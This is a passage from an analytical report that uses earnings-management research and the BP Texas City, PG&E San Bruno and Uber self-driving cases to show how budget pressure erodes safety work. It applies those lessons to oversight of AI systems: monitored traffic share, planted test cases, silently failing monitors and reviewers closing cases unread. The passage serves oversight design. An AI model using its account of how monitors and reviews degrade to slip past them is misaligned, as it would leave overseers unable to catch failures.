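OSHA's programme for collecting these records was last funded in 2011, and later researchers have mostly looked for the same pattern in other kinds of harm. UCLA Anderson Review lists several examples. Thomas and colleagues (2022) found that American companies released 15% more toxins when they were close to their profit forecasts than when they were far from them. Raghunandan (2021) found that companies that just met forecasts were nearly 14% more likely to underpay workers illegally, for example by denying them overtime. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied how easily managers could travel from headquarters to each site. Sites that were easier to reach normally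 had fewer workplace violations, but they had more when managers were under pressure to meet forecasts. Closer supervision from headquarters may therefore reduce violations or increase them, depending on the company's priorities that quarter.

Cuts made to meet earnings targets can also affect customers. *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish*, a study in *Management Science*, found that companies suspected of real earnings management recalled products more often. The link was stronger where managers had more to gain from meeting a target, and weaker where customers had more power over the company. Lowering product quality to meet a target also hurt the companies' later performance. The failure of an AI product is more like a recall than an injury, because a recall often begins with a fault that the company could have caught before or soon after release.

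### When cash runs short

A company can also cut spending on safety because it lacks money, whatever its profit target. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, used injury records from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 2002 to 2009, covering about 25,000 workplaces at 2,251 companies. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation (about 22% of its assets), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. The estimate compares each workplace with itself over time, so lasting differences between workplaces, such as a steel mill and an office, cannot explain the increase.

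Companies still choose how much to borrow, and badly run ones may both borrow too much and injure more people. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for events that changed how much cash a company had for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 a temporary tax break let American companies bring home foreign profits at a 5.25% tax rate instead of 35%. In 2007 and 2008 credit became hard to get, which hurt companies that happened to have large debts falling due. When oil prices rose, oil companies had more cash to spend on their non-oil businesses. In each case, Cohn and Wardlaw compared the affected workplaces with similar ones elsewhere.

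Injuries fell when companies gained cash and rose when they lost it. The estimates imply that injuries change by 8.4% to 11.9% when yearly cash flow changes by one standard deviation, or about 15% of a company's assets. Few companies experience a change that large. The tax break gave the average company that benefited little more than a quarter of that amount, so the associated fall in injuries was about 2.4%.

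The tax test is the most convincing of the three because injuries at the two groups of workplaces had followed nearly the same path beforehand. They had not done so in the credit-crisis test, and the oil test covers only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies. But the three events hit largely different companies, and a rival explanation would have to account for the same result in all three.

*The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2013), an earlier draft by the same researchers, suggests why safety spending is among the first things companies cut. Written contracts oblige a company to pay lenders, wages and warranty claims, while safety spending usually rests on an unwritten understanding with employees. Its benefits are also hard to quantify, and cutting it disrupts the company's plans less than closing a production line would.

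Ring-fenced cash would help an AI company keep its reviewers when money ran out, but it would do little to prevent cuts made to meet a profit target. Paying reviewers from a fund the company owns is still an expense, so it reduces profit. A manager trying to add $4 million to this year's profit could skip the reviews and leave the money in the fund. To prevent that, the company would need a rule requiring it to spend the money on reviews, or a contract requiring it to pay even if the reviews are skipped.

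### Problems with measuring abnormal spending

Most studies of real earnings management use Roychowdhury's measure or a similar one. According to Srivastava (2019), they treat the difference between a company's costs and those of its industry peers as the extent of the manipulation. But a discount retailer and a luxury one may belong to the same industry, and the discounter will seem to underspend every year even if it cuts nothing. Roychowdhury's equation explains 38% of the variation in discretionary spending on average, so much of the spending classified as abnormal may reflect ordinary differences between companies.

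Some accounting researchers doubt the whole literature on earnings management. *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management* (Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek, 2025) summarises their case, including Ball's (2013) complaint that the supposed manipulation is implausibly large and that auditors apparently fail to notice it despite having far better information than academics.

Gerakos and colleagues instead used later profit to test whether managers had raised earlier profit through over-optimistic accounting estimates, known as accruals management, or through real cuts. Both should lower later profit, but an over-optimistic estimate has to be corrected in later accounts, while a real cut should lead to lost sales and less cash. In annual data, they studied companies that reported slightly higher profit without any growth in sales. A mixture of 35% real and 65% accruals management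 fitted the pattern best. In quarterly data, they compared companies that just met analysts' forecasts for the fourth quarter with companies that just missed, and found accruals management but no sign of real cuts. They think managers have too little time to change a company's operations in the last few weeks of a quarter.

This conflicts with the survey, in which most executives said they would cut spending near the end of a quarter. Perhaps executives overestimate what they can do in that time. The test also assumes that a real cut reduces the company's sales in the next period. Cutting an oversight budget that prevents one incident in several decades would usually leave sales unchanged for years, so such a test would probably miss it.

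### Do bad results cause the injuries?

Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's debt in the two previous years predicted injuries. Injuries cost money, so they could be the cause of a company's financial trouble rather than the result. But if accidents were driving companies to borrow, injuries should have been linked to debt in later years, and the study found no clear link.

A third factor, such as heavy demand, is harder to rule out. A company with more orders than it can easily handle might injure more workers and also earn just enough to meet its forecast, without cutting any budget. Caskey and Ozel partly answer this objection. The busiest companies should be among those that beat forecasts comfortably, and the companies that did so had fewer injuries.

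By contrast, Filer and Golbe (2003), whom Cohn and Wardlaw discuss, had earlier found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. Their sample was small, and they counted violations found by inspectors rather than injuries. A company short of money might keep doing what inspectors check and spend less on everything else. If so, passing audits would be poor evidence that an AI company had protected its oversight.

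### Companies that did better afterwards

*The Relation Between Earnings Management Using Real Activities Manipulation and Future Performance* (Gunny, 2010) most directly challenges the idea that these cuts do damage. Gunny identified companies that seemed to have used spending cuts or similar methods to just avoid a loss or just match the previous year's profit. These companies later performed better than those that did not use such methods and either missed or just met the same benchmarks. Managers may have gained something useful by meeting the target, or they may have known that a good year was coming and wanted to signal it.

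Unlike Gunny, Bhojraj and colleagues (2009) found that performance deteriorated. Beyer, Nabar and Rapley (2018) compare the two results and suggest that some companies use real cuts to signal good prospects while others use them opportunistically. *Real Activities Manipulation and Firm Valuation* argues that real cuts damage a company's future cash flow more than accounting adjustments do.

Gunny's finding is a good reason not to assume that every cut before a deadline is harmful. A company that expects a strong year can postpone some advertising and make up for it later. The finding is much weaker evidence about spending that guards against rare losses, because most companies that made a bad cut there would still save money and perform well for years.

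### What carries over to AI oversight

None of these studies looked at AI, but the accounting incentive is the same. Oversight may also be quicker to cut than the spending they examined. Gerakos and colleagues doubt that managers can change operations in a few weeks. That is reasonable for a factory, but an AI company that rents computing power by the hour can halve the share of traffic it monitors by changing a setting, and start saving money the same day.

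The pressure to meet earnings targets will vary among AI companies. An established company that analysts follow resembles the companies in the studies. For a young developer that is still losing money, the evidence is mixed. *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* found a weaker link with recalls at companies with more opportunities to grow, consistent with Stein's theory. But Roychowdhury found deeper cuts at companies whose share price was high relative to their assets, a common sign of expected growth. A young developer may have more to fear from running short of cash than from missing an earnings target, especially if it relies on investors to pay for its computing.

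The size of this effect cannot be applied to AI companies. Researchers could detect a 12% difference in injuries because injuries are common, at around four a year for every 100 workers. Suppose that AI companies had a serious incident in 1% of years, and that pressure to meet targets raised this to 1.12%. Researchers would need about 114,000 company-years of records with the pressure, and as many without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing oversight with planted cases before and after the end of a financial year would be more practical.

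The conditions that weakened the injury effect are useful only as an analogy for AI oversight. Unions, insurers and government customers could learn about injuries and penalize the company for them. The company also lost working time and paid higher wages because the injured people were its own employees. Many people harmed by an AI system have no dealings with the company that runs it, so more of the pressure would have to come from insurers and large customers. Insurers and government buyers could judge a company's safety because it had to record its injuries. A buyer of AI services would need something comparable, such as regular figures on how much traffic the company monitors and how many planted cases it catches.

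## BP's Texas City refinery: budget cuts before the 2005 explosion

An explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, near Houston, killed 15 people and injured 180 on 23 March 2005. In its final report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes over a decade of cuts to maintenance, training and staff. The report draws on 370 interviews and more than 30,000 documents. Investigators could read BP's own audits and emails, whereas researchers who study earnings targets usually have to infer cuts from published accounts.

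### Falling spending under two owners

The American oil company Amoco owned the refinery until it merged with BP at the end of 1998. Between 1992 and 1999, the refinery's maintenance spending fell by 41%. Its fixed costs, which include pay, training and routine maintenance, fell by 52%.

Amoco also chose not to replace some of the refinery's old blowdown drums, vessels that collect liquid and vapour when pressure in a unit gets too high. These drums vented straight into the air through a stack, whereas a safer design sends the vapour to a flare, which burns it. In 1992 Amoco's planners left the replacements out of their ten-year capital plan because they did not expect regulators to require them. Amoco did not fund a broader project that would have removed every such stack at a cost of $400 million.

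In 1999 BP's chief executive set business units a target of cutting their cash costs by at least 25% from 1998 levels by 2001. The head of refining told his managers to treat this as a directive. One refinery manager thought the cut was unsafe after years of earlier cuts and refused to make it in full. Texas City cut its fixed costs by 23% in a single year. If the 23% is comparable with the 52%, Amoco had already removed more than a third of the refinery's fixed costs before BP set its 25% target.

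### How the budget process worked

BP's executives began by setting a uniform percentage cut to each business's past spending, so a refinery with neglected equipment had to cut the same share as one in good repair.

Texas City's managers then looked for costs they could cut while keeping the plant running. They cut inspection and maintenance staff, fire drills, safety meetings and some of the work done in planned shutdowns. They also put one control-room operator in charge of two units that had each had their own operator, and later added a third. Between 1998 and 2004, the training department for BP's sites in the area lost half its $2.8 million budget and 20 of its 28 staff.

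The refinery had a procedure, known as management of change, for reviewing how changes to equipment, operations and staffing would affect safety. Managers generally did not apply it to budget cuts, and federal rules did not require them to. The board asked OSHA to add that requirement. In March 2025 this was the only one of the 26 recommendations from the case still open, according to the board's review *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*.

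Once managers had set a budget, it limited what staff did about the risks they found. In 2003, auditors working under BP's own health and safety policy described a "checkbook mentality", in which the site spent the money on hand and did not increase the budget, even when it was too small to deal with known risks.

In 2002, engineers designing a flare line for a new unit asked whether to make it large enough to serve the neighbouring isomerization unit too. That unit, which raised the octane of gasoline, still had a blowdown drum that vented into the air. A smaller line would save $150,000. A refinery manager told the engineers to build only what BP had already approved and "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases". The drum was involved in the explosion three years later, though connecting it to the flare line would presumably have cost more than $150,000.

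The cuts also made later spending look wasteful. Neglected equipment broke down, and emergency repairs pushed the refinery over budget. By 2004, a comparison with similar refineries showed that Texas City spent more on maintenance, so its managers set a goal of cutting that spending by 25%. Du Pont's high maintenance costs had also resulted partly from earlier cuts.

Legal requirements protected some spending. In 1999 managers planned to stop, at least temporarily, all training that OSHA did not require. When the estimated cost of a project to clean up waste streams rose from $6 million to $89 million, managers kept only the parts needed to meet the legal limit on benzene.

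A requirement that nobody enforced gave much less protection. By 2005, a federally required study of the isomerization unit's pressure-relief system was 13 years overdue, according to a summary by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007). Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the board, told Congress that OSHA had collected only $77,860 in fines from the refinery in the 20 years before the explosion (*Testimony of Carolyn W. Merritt*, 2007). By 2004, Texas City's share of the savings on training was more than ten times that amount each year.

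### Three years of warnings

In 2002, a new director of BP's sites in the area found the refinery "in complete decline" and ordered a study. The team counted more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in 2000 and 2001, found many overdue inspections and expressed serious concern about a major accident. It recommended spending an extra $235 million on maintenance, mostly for infrastructure such as docks and storage tanks.

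A senior BP executive asked how the site had got into such a poor state. The follow-up analysis, finished that October, concluded that the site's problems were "clearly linked to the reduction in maintenance spending over the last decade". The same month, the executive in charge of refining told managers that the business was in financial "crisis mode". The manager of the refinery area that included the isomerization unit then told supervisors to cut spending, including on new training courses.

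BP increased spending, but mainly on infrastructure and on repairs after breakdowns. In 2004 a fire at the refinery caused $30 million of damage, and two other accidents killed three people. Late that year, BP's refining executives asked for another 25% cut in the 2005 budget. The refinery's manager objected and got less than half of the cut reversed.

In January 2005, consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". The refinery's safety plan, dated 15 March, listed a key risk that someone would be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months.

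Eight days later, workers restarted a tower in the isomerization unit after a month of maintenance. They pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours with the outlet valve closed. The control-room gauge showed about 8 feet of liquid and falling, but the level was actually 158 feet in the 170-foot tower. The liquid overflowed into the blowdown drum and shot out of the stack. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 people, all contractors working in or near temporary trailers, the closest of which stood 121 feet from the drum.

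### Why the warnings did not register

BP's executives judged safety mainly by the recordable injury rate, which mostly reflects common accidents such as falls. A refinery can lower the rate by getting people to follow work rules, without repairing the equipment that prevents explosions. BP's version also counted a death the same as any other injury.

In July 2004, the refinery reported its "best ever" injury rate to the visiting head of refining. Texas City was improving by the measure Caskey and Ozel used, but the number of equipment leaks rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. If other companies also reduce common injuries while neglecting rarer dangers, injury studies will understate the harm from budget cuts.

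Bonuses reinforced the mistake, as the theory of rewards for measured tasks predicts. Under the site's bonus plan, cost measures counted for 50% and safety for 10%. In 2003 and 2004, the only safety measure was the injury rate. The plan had also counted on-time completion of tasks meant to prevent major accidents, but BP removed that measure in 2003. The share of these tasks completed on time fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The refinery's process safety manager linked the fall to the change in the bonus formula.

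Bad news also failed to reach BP's headquarters in London. A 2004 report to BP's chief executive described "real advancements" in safety across the refining business and left out the three major accidents at Texas City. A safety executive later told investigators that BP's leaders had considered intervening further at the refinery but held back because injury rates had improved.

Managers rarely stayed long enough to face the results of their decisions. The refinery had five plant managers between 2001 and 2003. The consultants who ran the 2005 survey noted that injuries counted against managers immediately, but the consequences of neglected equipment might come "on someone else's watch".

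### Corroded pipelines in Alaska

In March 2006, BP discovered a pipeline leak at Prudhoe Bay, its oil field in northern Alaska. A statement published by the Senate Energy Committee put the leak at about 5,000 barrels, the largest spill ever on Alaska's North Slope. BP had another spill there in August, according to *Enforcement Action Details* from PHMSA, the US pipeline regulator.

Merritt compared the two cases using a report by Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm BP had hired. The consultants found that BP based its Alaska budgets on "top-down targets" and what it thought it could afford, with no analysis to put the most serious risks first. BP had cut corrosion-control staff and postponed work on its pipelines. Managers' performance contracts again used the injury rate as their only explicit target for risk. Merritt called the budget finding "essentially identical" to the checkbook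 mentality at Texas City, although her agency had not itself investigated the leaks.

The consultants concluded that larger budgets alone would not have prevented the leaks, Loy reported in *Savings undercut pipeline upkeep*. BP had wrongly classed the pipelines as low risk, so it might have spent any extra money elsewhere. A spending floor for AI oversight could fail in the same way if a company misjudged which of its systems needed the most checking.

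### How far the cuts explain the explosion

BP agreed that the accident was preventable but disputed the role of its budgets. Its spokesman told Snow (2006) that the company's own investigation had not identified budget decisions as a critical factor or an immediate cause. He said maintenance spending had risen 40% in five years and was above the industry average per barrel. According to the NZ Herald, BP said after the board's final report that it strongly disagreed with parts of it but would consider the recommendations.

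The 40% increase is a weaker defence than it sounds. If the figures are comparable, a 41% cut followed by a 40% rise would still leave maintenance spending 17% below its 1992 level, even before adjusting for inflation. The board also found that much of the increase paid for environmental projects and emergency repairs.

BP's other argument depends on what counts as a cause. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006), BP's investigators looked for factors without which the accident would not have happened. A budget cut made years earlier can rarely pass that test, because it makes several failures more likely without making any one of them certain.

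Some of the failures had little to do with money. Workers misunderstood an instruction about where to send the liquid, and BP had no rules for passing information between shifts. Managers had put the trailers close to the unit largely for convenience. Merritt thought that following existing federal safety rules would probably have prevented the accident.

Other failures had a clearer link to the cuts. The control-room operator was poorly trained, had no second operator to help, and had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. Managers knew before the restart that the tower's level gauge was faulty. The strongest evidence concerns the blowdown drum, which had no flare. The board concluded that a flare would have prevented the disaster or made it much less severe, and that cost had discouraged managers from installing one.

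The case still cannot show how much the cuts raised the risk. BP sought the same 25% cut at its other refineries, and none of them had an explosion on this scale. An investigation that starts from a disaster provides little evidence of how often similar cuts do no visible harm.

The explosion cost more than $1.5 billion. BP set aside $1.6 billion to settle claims, according to the NZ Herald. Accounting rules would not have let BP make a similar provision for future maintenance.

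### Signs of erosion and their counterparts in AI oversight

Texas City's managers had better evidence than the injury rate, mostly from routine records of whether safety work was getting done. An AI company could keep similar records.

| Sign at Texas City before the explosion | Possible counterpart in AI oversight |
|---|---|
| Staff completed fewer safety tasks on time | A growing backlog of flagged cases awaiting review |
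| Operators expected one high-level alarm to sound during every restart | Alerts so frequent that staff stop reading them |
| A second alarm was broken, and its silence reassured the operator | A monitor that has stopped working and so reports no problems |
| The tower's level rose above the gauge's range in over three-quarters of restarts in five years, and nobody investigated | Repeated near misses that staff treat as normal |
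| Breakdowns used up the maintenance budget | Incidents that take staff away from testing and updating monitors |
| The injury rate improved while leaks increased | Fewer user complaints while monitors miss more planted test cases |

A growing backlog can also mean that a company's monitors have started to catch more, so managers would need to track it alongside the flagging threshold, the amount of traffic and the number of reviewers.

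Records of completed work can also be misleading. Texas City's maintenance staff could close a job order without doing the repair. One person's records for 2003 and 2004 showed that all the operators had received their performance appraisals, but the 2004 audit found that only 25% of those in the isomerization unit got one each year. AI reviewers under pressure could clear a backlog in the same way, by closing cases without reading them. Planted test cases would expose this if the reviewers could not tell them from real ones.

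## Pacific Gas and Electric: safety money spent elsewhere, and the account created to stop it

On 9 September 2010 a gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, killing eight people, injuring 58 and destroying 38 homes. The pipeline belonged to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which has an exclusive franchise to deliver gas and electricity across much of northern and central California. Because customers cannot switch to another network, a state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), decides how much the company may charge.

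BP did not have to justify the size of its Texas City maintenance budget to anyone outside the company. PG&E, however, had charged customers based on spending plans that the commission approved, so auditors could check whether the company had followed them.

### How a utility gains by inspecting less

PG&E filed a general rate case every three years, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *PG&E Spending Accountability Report*. In each case, the utility forecast its costs, other parties contested the forecast, and the commission decided how much to approve. The approved total then works as a budget, according to Flannelly (2026), who writes for the Public Advocates Office, which represents customers at the commission. Shareholders keep any unspent money as extra profit and cover any overspending.

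This gives a utility a reason to find cheaper ways of working, and customers benefit later, when the commission factors the lower costs into new rates. But shareholders gain just as much if the utility inspects fewer miles of pipe or inspects them less thoroughly.

PG&E made a saving of this kind in 2009. It had planned to inspect some pipelines with "smart pigs", devices that travel through a pipe and examine it from inside. It switched to a cheaper method that looks for corrosion from outside, and postponed inspecting another 41 miles. The switch saved $6 million, according to *Presiding Officer's Decision* (Wetzell, 2014), the ruling by the judge who heard the San Bruno case. Customers' rates did not depend on the inspection method, so a saving like this adds to profit unless other costs offset it.

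### The audit of the large pipelines

After the explosion, Overland Consulting audited PG&E for the commission. Its first audit covered transmission lines, the large high-pressure pipes like the one at San Bruno. When the audit came out in January 2012, PG&E (2012) conceded that its past gas operations "were not what they should have been" and did not contest the figures.

PG&E later hired an expert who did contest them. Overland accepted four of his changes to its estimate of approved capital spending, and the shortfall grew from $95.4 million to $116.7 million. The table shows the corrected figures from Overland's witness, in *Rebuttal Testimony of Gary Harpster* (Harpster, 2012), next to those of PG&E's expert.

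| Compared with the approved amount | Overland | PG&E's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Operations and maintenance, 1997–2010 | $40 million below | $19 million above |
| Capital spending, 1997–2010 | $117 million below | $262 million above |
| Revenue, 1999–2010 | $244 million above | $515.5 million above |

Both sides agreed that PG&E had collected more than the approved revenue, but they disagreed about whether it had also spent less than planned. *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures*, by the consulting firm Brattle, concluded that PG&E had spent at least the approved amounts over 12 years.

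Part of the disagreement was about what counts as maintenance. PG&E's expert included $22 million that the company had spent responding to the San Bruno explosion. Without that money, his $19 million of overspending becomes about $3 million of underspending. An AI company could make its oversight budget look larger in the same way, by including the cleanup after an incident that better monitoring would have prevented.

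The larger problem was that nobody had written down most of the approved amounts. In 13 of the 14 years, the commission had set transmission rates by accepting a negotiated settlement, which fixed what customers would pay but not what PG&E would spend on each activity. Both experts therefore had to infer the approved amounts from the rates. For 2008 to 2010, Overland estimated the approved capital spending at $662 million and PG&E's expert estimated it at $335 million, while PG&E actually spent $610 million. PG&E's expert had projected from 2005 figures, but Harpster argued that the settlement for those years reflected PG&E's later, larger plans.

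Wetzell decided that neither method was good enough to show whether PG&E had underspent, except in 2004, when the commission itself had ruled on the forecasts. The two experts largely agreed that PG&E spent about $70 million less than approved that year. Wetzell added that PG&E's accounts did not separate safety spending from other operating costs, so even an agreed total would not have shown how much went on safety.

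Even if Overland was right, PG&E did not simply keep $117 million of customers' money. Investors pay for a new pipe, and customers repay them over its life through charges for depreciation and a return on the investment. If PG&E left out a $10 million pipe, it would still collect roughly $280,000 a year in depreciation at its 2005 rate, plus the return, but only until the commission next reset its rates. Skipping $10 million of inspections would save the full $10 million at once.

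The shortfall was also uneven. By Overland's figures, PG&E spent less capital than approved in eight years and more in the other six. It underspent by $102 million between 1997 and 2000, then overspent by $80 million in the next two years. An auditor who looked at a single year could have found either underspending or overspending.

### Cuts in PG&E's own documents

Wetzell could still ask whether PG&E had spent less than safe operation required. PG&E's own expert had testified that this question was separate from the approved amount, because it might have made sense to spend more or less than that. Much of the evidence came from internal documents that Harpster described in testimony PG&E did not rebut.

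In autumn 2007, a company review warned that PG&E's "long-term reliable operation is jeopardized at the current level of funding". The 2008 budget for maintenance projects was nevertheless 47% below what the transmission business had requested. Engineers wanted to use smart pigs on the pipelines under the most stress, but a 2008 review described this as unaffordable at current funding. Smart pigs inspected about 125 miles of pipeline a year from 2005 to 2008, but only 26 miles in 2009 and 2010.

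Urgent work also displaced preventive work, as it had at Texas City. In October 2009 PG&E suspended corrosion maintenance for the rest of the year so crews could repair leaks. In 2010 it adopted a plan to postpone every pipeline project that neither safety codes nor contracts required.

Wetzell concluded that these cuts were an unsafe practice and broke state law from January 2008 until the explosion. He rejected the commission staff's claim that the violation began in 1998, because most of the evidence concerned the last three years.

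It is less clear that more money would have prevented the explosion. The pipe failed at a seam that was only partly welded when PG&E installed it in 1956. An external corrosion survey cannot find such a defect, and Wetzell found that federal rules required PG&E to use a method that could. PG&E had also briefly raised the pressure in many pipelines, including this one, slightly above the permitted maximum. If PG&E had run a line above its five-year high, it would have had to treat weld defects as unstable and pay for more demanding tests. PG&E avoided this by setting a high peak in advance.

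But PG&E's records described the failed section as seamless pipe, and its 2004 inspection plan listed no threat from welds there. Even with a larger budget, PG&E might have sent smart pigs through other pipelines first. BP had made a similar mistake in Alaska when it classed corroding pipelines as low risk.

### The audit of neighbourhood pipes

Overland's second audit, in 2013, covered distribution, the small pipes that carry gas to homes. Van Derbeken, in *PG&E shorted gas-system safety, audit finds*, reported that from 1999 to 2010 PG&E left unspent more than $50 million it had received to maintain and repair these pipes. From 2003 to 2010, it made $202 million more profit on distribution than it was entitled to earn. Some of that $202 million was unspent money for billing and administration rather than safety. According to Associated Press' *Audit* (2013), the distribution business earned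 an average return on equity of 12.7% over those eight years, compared with the 11.3% the commission had authorised.

Overland could not trace exactly what PG&E had done with the money, because once customers' payments enter a company's general funds, nobody can match an unspent dollar with a particular dividend or bonus. PG&E disputed some of the findings and replied that in recent years it had spent more on improvements than customers had paid for, which does not contradict a shortfall in earlier years.

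Van Derbeken also describes a bonus scheme that made the pipes look safer than they were. Until 2007, PG&E's managers earned bonuses if their crews reported fewer leaks. After the scheme ended, PG&E had to inspect the whole system again, and crews reported nearly ten times as many high-priority leaks each year as before. A regulator who saw only spending and leak reports in 2006 could have concluded that the budget was low because the pipes were in good condition.

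### The 2015 penalty

In 2015 the commission ordered PG&E's shareholders to pay $1.6 billion, the largest penalty it had ever imposed, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *CPUC Penalizes PG&E $1.6 Billion for Pipeline Violations*. The total had four parts:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Improvements to transmission pipeline safety | $850 million |
| Refund to gas customers | $400 million |
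| Fine paid to the state | $300 million |
| Other safety remedies | About $50 million |

Two of the commission's judges had proposed a $1.4 billion penalty, including a $950 million fine. The commission's president argued for directing much of the money to pipeline safety instead (Picker, 2015). PG&E would normally earn a return on new pipes, but the commission barred it from earning one on the capital spending in the $850 million.

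The penalty covered the explosion and long-standing violations in record-keeping and pipeline classification, so it did not measure what PG&E had saved. It came more than four years after the explosion, and some of the executives Overland blamed had left by 2013.

### One-way and two-way balancing accounts

The commission already had a way to keep utilities from profiting by underspending. According to Flannelly, it used a one-way balancing account for tree trimming in PG&E's 2003 rate case because the company had repeatedly spent less than approved on that work. A balancing account records how much a utility collects for a particular activity and how much it spends. With a one-way account, the utility returns unspent money to customers, and its shareholders cover any spending above the approved amount. With a two-way account, the utility also returns unspent money but can recover extra spending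 from customers.

Suppose PG&E collects $100 million for pipe inspection.

| Rule | PG&E spends $80 million | PG&E spends $115 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary budget | Shareholders keep $20 million | Shareholders bear $15 million |
| One-way account | Customers get $20 million back | Shareholders bear $15 million |
| Two-way account | Customers get $20 million back | Customers can be charged the extra $15 million |

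California law now requires a balancing account for work on the integrity of transmission pipelines. Under the section in FindLaw's *California Code, Public Utilities Code*, a gas company must return unspent money, with interest, at the end of each rate case cycle. The commission may choose a two-way account instead.

With a one-way account, a manager who cuts inspection spending from $100 million to $80 million adds nothing to profit, because the company owes the $20 million to customers. The rule still gives managers no positive reason to spend the money. It does allow for delays, since a company that falls behind in the first year of a cycle can catch up in the third without losing the funds.

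The protection stops at $100 million, so if inspectors find more corrosion than forecast, every further dollar comes out of profit, as it would under an ordinary budget. PG&E faced this pressure in 2009, when urgent repairs pushed pipeline maintenance $6.3 million over budget and the company responded with cost cuts, including strict controls on hiring. A one-way account protects funding for planned work but not for the extra work a bad year may require. It also gives the company a reason to ask for a generous forecast, since the company can return any money it doesn't use.

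A two-way account removes the pressure to stop spending at the limit, but it also gives a utility less reason to control costs. In a second article, Flannelly (2026) argues that such accounts shift risk from shareholders to customers and give utilities less reason to forecast accurately. PG&E's recent problem has often been overspending. CPUC staff found that in 2020 the company spent 20% more than approved on capital and 44% more on operations and maintenance, mostly because of wildfire prevention work. Some of that work was probably overdue, so the figures do not show how much of the excess was waste.

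Both kinds of account record what the company owes customers, but neither requires it to hold the cash in a separate bank account. PG&E normally adds interest at the rate on three-month commercial paper, which is short-term corporate debt. A company short of cash could therefore postpone inspections and in effect borrow the money from its customers at a low rate until the end of the cycle.

### What auditors found in the accounts

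A balancing account works only if someone checks what the company charges to it. The California State Auditor (2014) concluded that the commission lacked adequate processes for overseeing these accounts. The commission's own auditors have since examined PG&E's accounts for 2021 and 2024.

CPUC's *Audit of Pacific Gas & Electric Company's Balancing Accounts* (2024) made nine findings about the 2021 accounts. PG&E reported that customers owed it a net $5.2 billion across 120 accounts, which was $3.3 billion too much. Nearly all of the error came from one account that did not belong in the report. Smaller mistakes, including charges PG&E had put in the wrong accounts, accounted for another $1.4 million.

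PG&E said it had dealt with all nine findings, but CPUC's *Balancing Accounts Performance Audit* (2026), published in June and covering 2024, found that four remained unresolved. PG&E had again reported the wrong total, this time $3.3 million too low. That is about a thousandth of the earlier error and only 0.2% of the correct balance, but it is more worrying that the same kind of mistake recurred after PG&E had changed its procedures to prevent it. The company had misstated the balances of 26 accounts, left out six and included one that it had closed in 2022. It also overstated interest by $893,476, mostly because of an incorrect formula. PG&E did not dispute any of the findings.

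The auditors found few problems with the spending itself. In the 2024 accounts, they checked $167 million of costs and questioned about $397,000, or 0.24%. For 2021, they questioned about $1.6 million out of $969 million. They chose which payments to check by judgment rather than at random, so these rates may not hold for the payments they didn't check. The 2024 sample included $7.9 million from the account for transmission pipeline integrity, where they reported no unsupported or duplicate spending.

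Such checks are better at finding missing paperwork than misplaced costs. For 2024, the auditors noticed that a contractor had billed 16 hours for a worker who had done eight, an overcharge of $2,200. They would find it much harder to notice that a manager had charged half of an engineer's salary to pipeline integrity when the engineer spent most of the year on something else. A company with $20 million left in a one-way account has a reason to mischarge costs like this, because it can use the money to pay for work that would otherwise reduce profit.

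The audits also reveal little about whether the work was useful. To check that the work behind a few payments had taken place, the auditors visited five buildings to look for solar panels and checked trees at 26 locations. They did not assess whether PG&E had trimmed the trees most likely to start a fire. Likewise, a company could keep its inspection account in perfect order while using a method that cannot find bad welds. It would have to refund the money saved by choosing a cheaper method, so it would gain less from the choice, but the bad welds would still go undetected.

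Each account also takes work to supervise, and PG&E should have reported 108 accounts for 2024. In a third article, Flannelly (2026) notes that the commission often reviews accounts one at a time, which can hide their combined effect, and recommends giving each an expiry or reassessment date.

### What an AI company lacks

No regulator sets an AI company's revenue or approves an amount for it to spend on oversight. Its customers pay a market price, no part of which is designated for oversight and owed back if unspent. Without an approved amount, there is no baseline for measuring underspending. Even for years in which a regulator had set PG&E's rates, two experts with access to its accounts could not agree on the approved amount.

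AI companies also lack captive customers. PG&E can recover extra spending through a two-way account because households cannot get their gas from another network. An AI company that added a surcharge after a year of heavy attacks could lose customers to a rival that had spent less.

A contract could reproduce part of the one-way account. The example company from earlier sections, with $400 million in revenue and a $10 million oversight budget, could list a 2.5% oversight charge on each bill and promise to refund any of it not spent on oversight. Its managers could then not close a $4 million profit gap by cutting $4 million from oversight, because the company would owe that money to customers.

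However, the customers would have to want the oversight more than the refund. Many of PG&E's customers live near its pipes and have an obvious interest in keeping them safe. A business that buys AI agents may bear little of the harm they do to other people, and might be happy to take the refund. It would also need the right to inspect the AI company's books, where costs could easily be assigned to the wrong account because the same engineers may work on monitoring and on the product, and the same chips can run a safeguard classifier one hour and serve customers the next.

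## Uber's self-driving cars: from two safety operators to one

In autumn 2017 Uber cut the number of people watching each of its self-driving test cars from two to one. About five months later, on 18 March 2018, one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was streaming a television show on her phone, and a camera in the car recorded what she did. Uber had cut human oversight of an AI system, whereas BP and PG&E had cut maintenance of pipes and equipment.

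### What the second operator did

The fullest account of the change is in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. When the cars carried two operators, one sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, ready to take over. The other, called an event tagger, sat alongside with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual on the road or in the system's behaviour.

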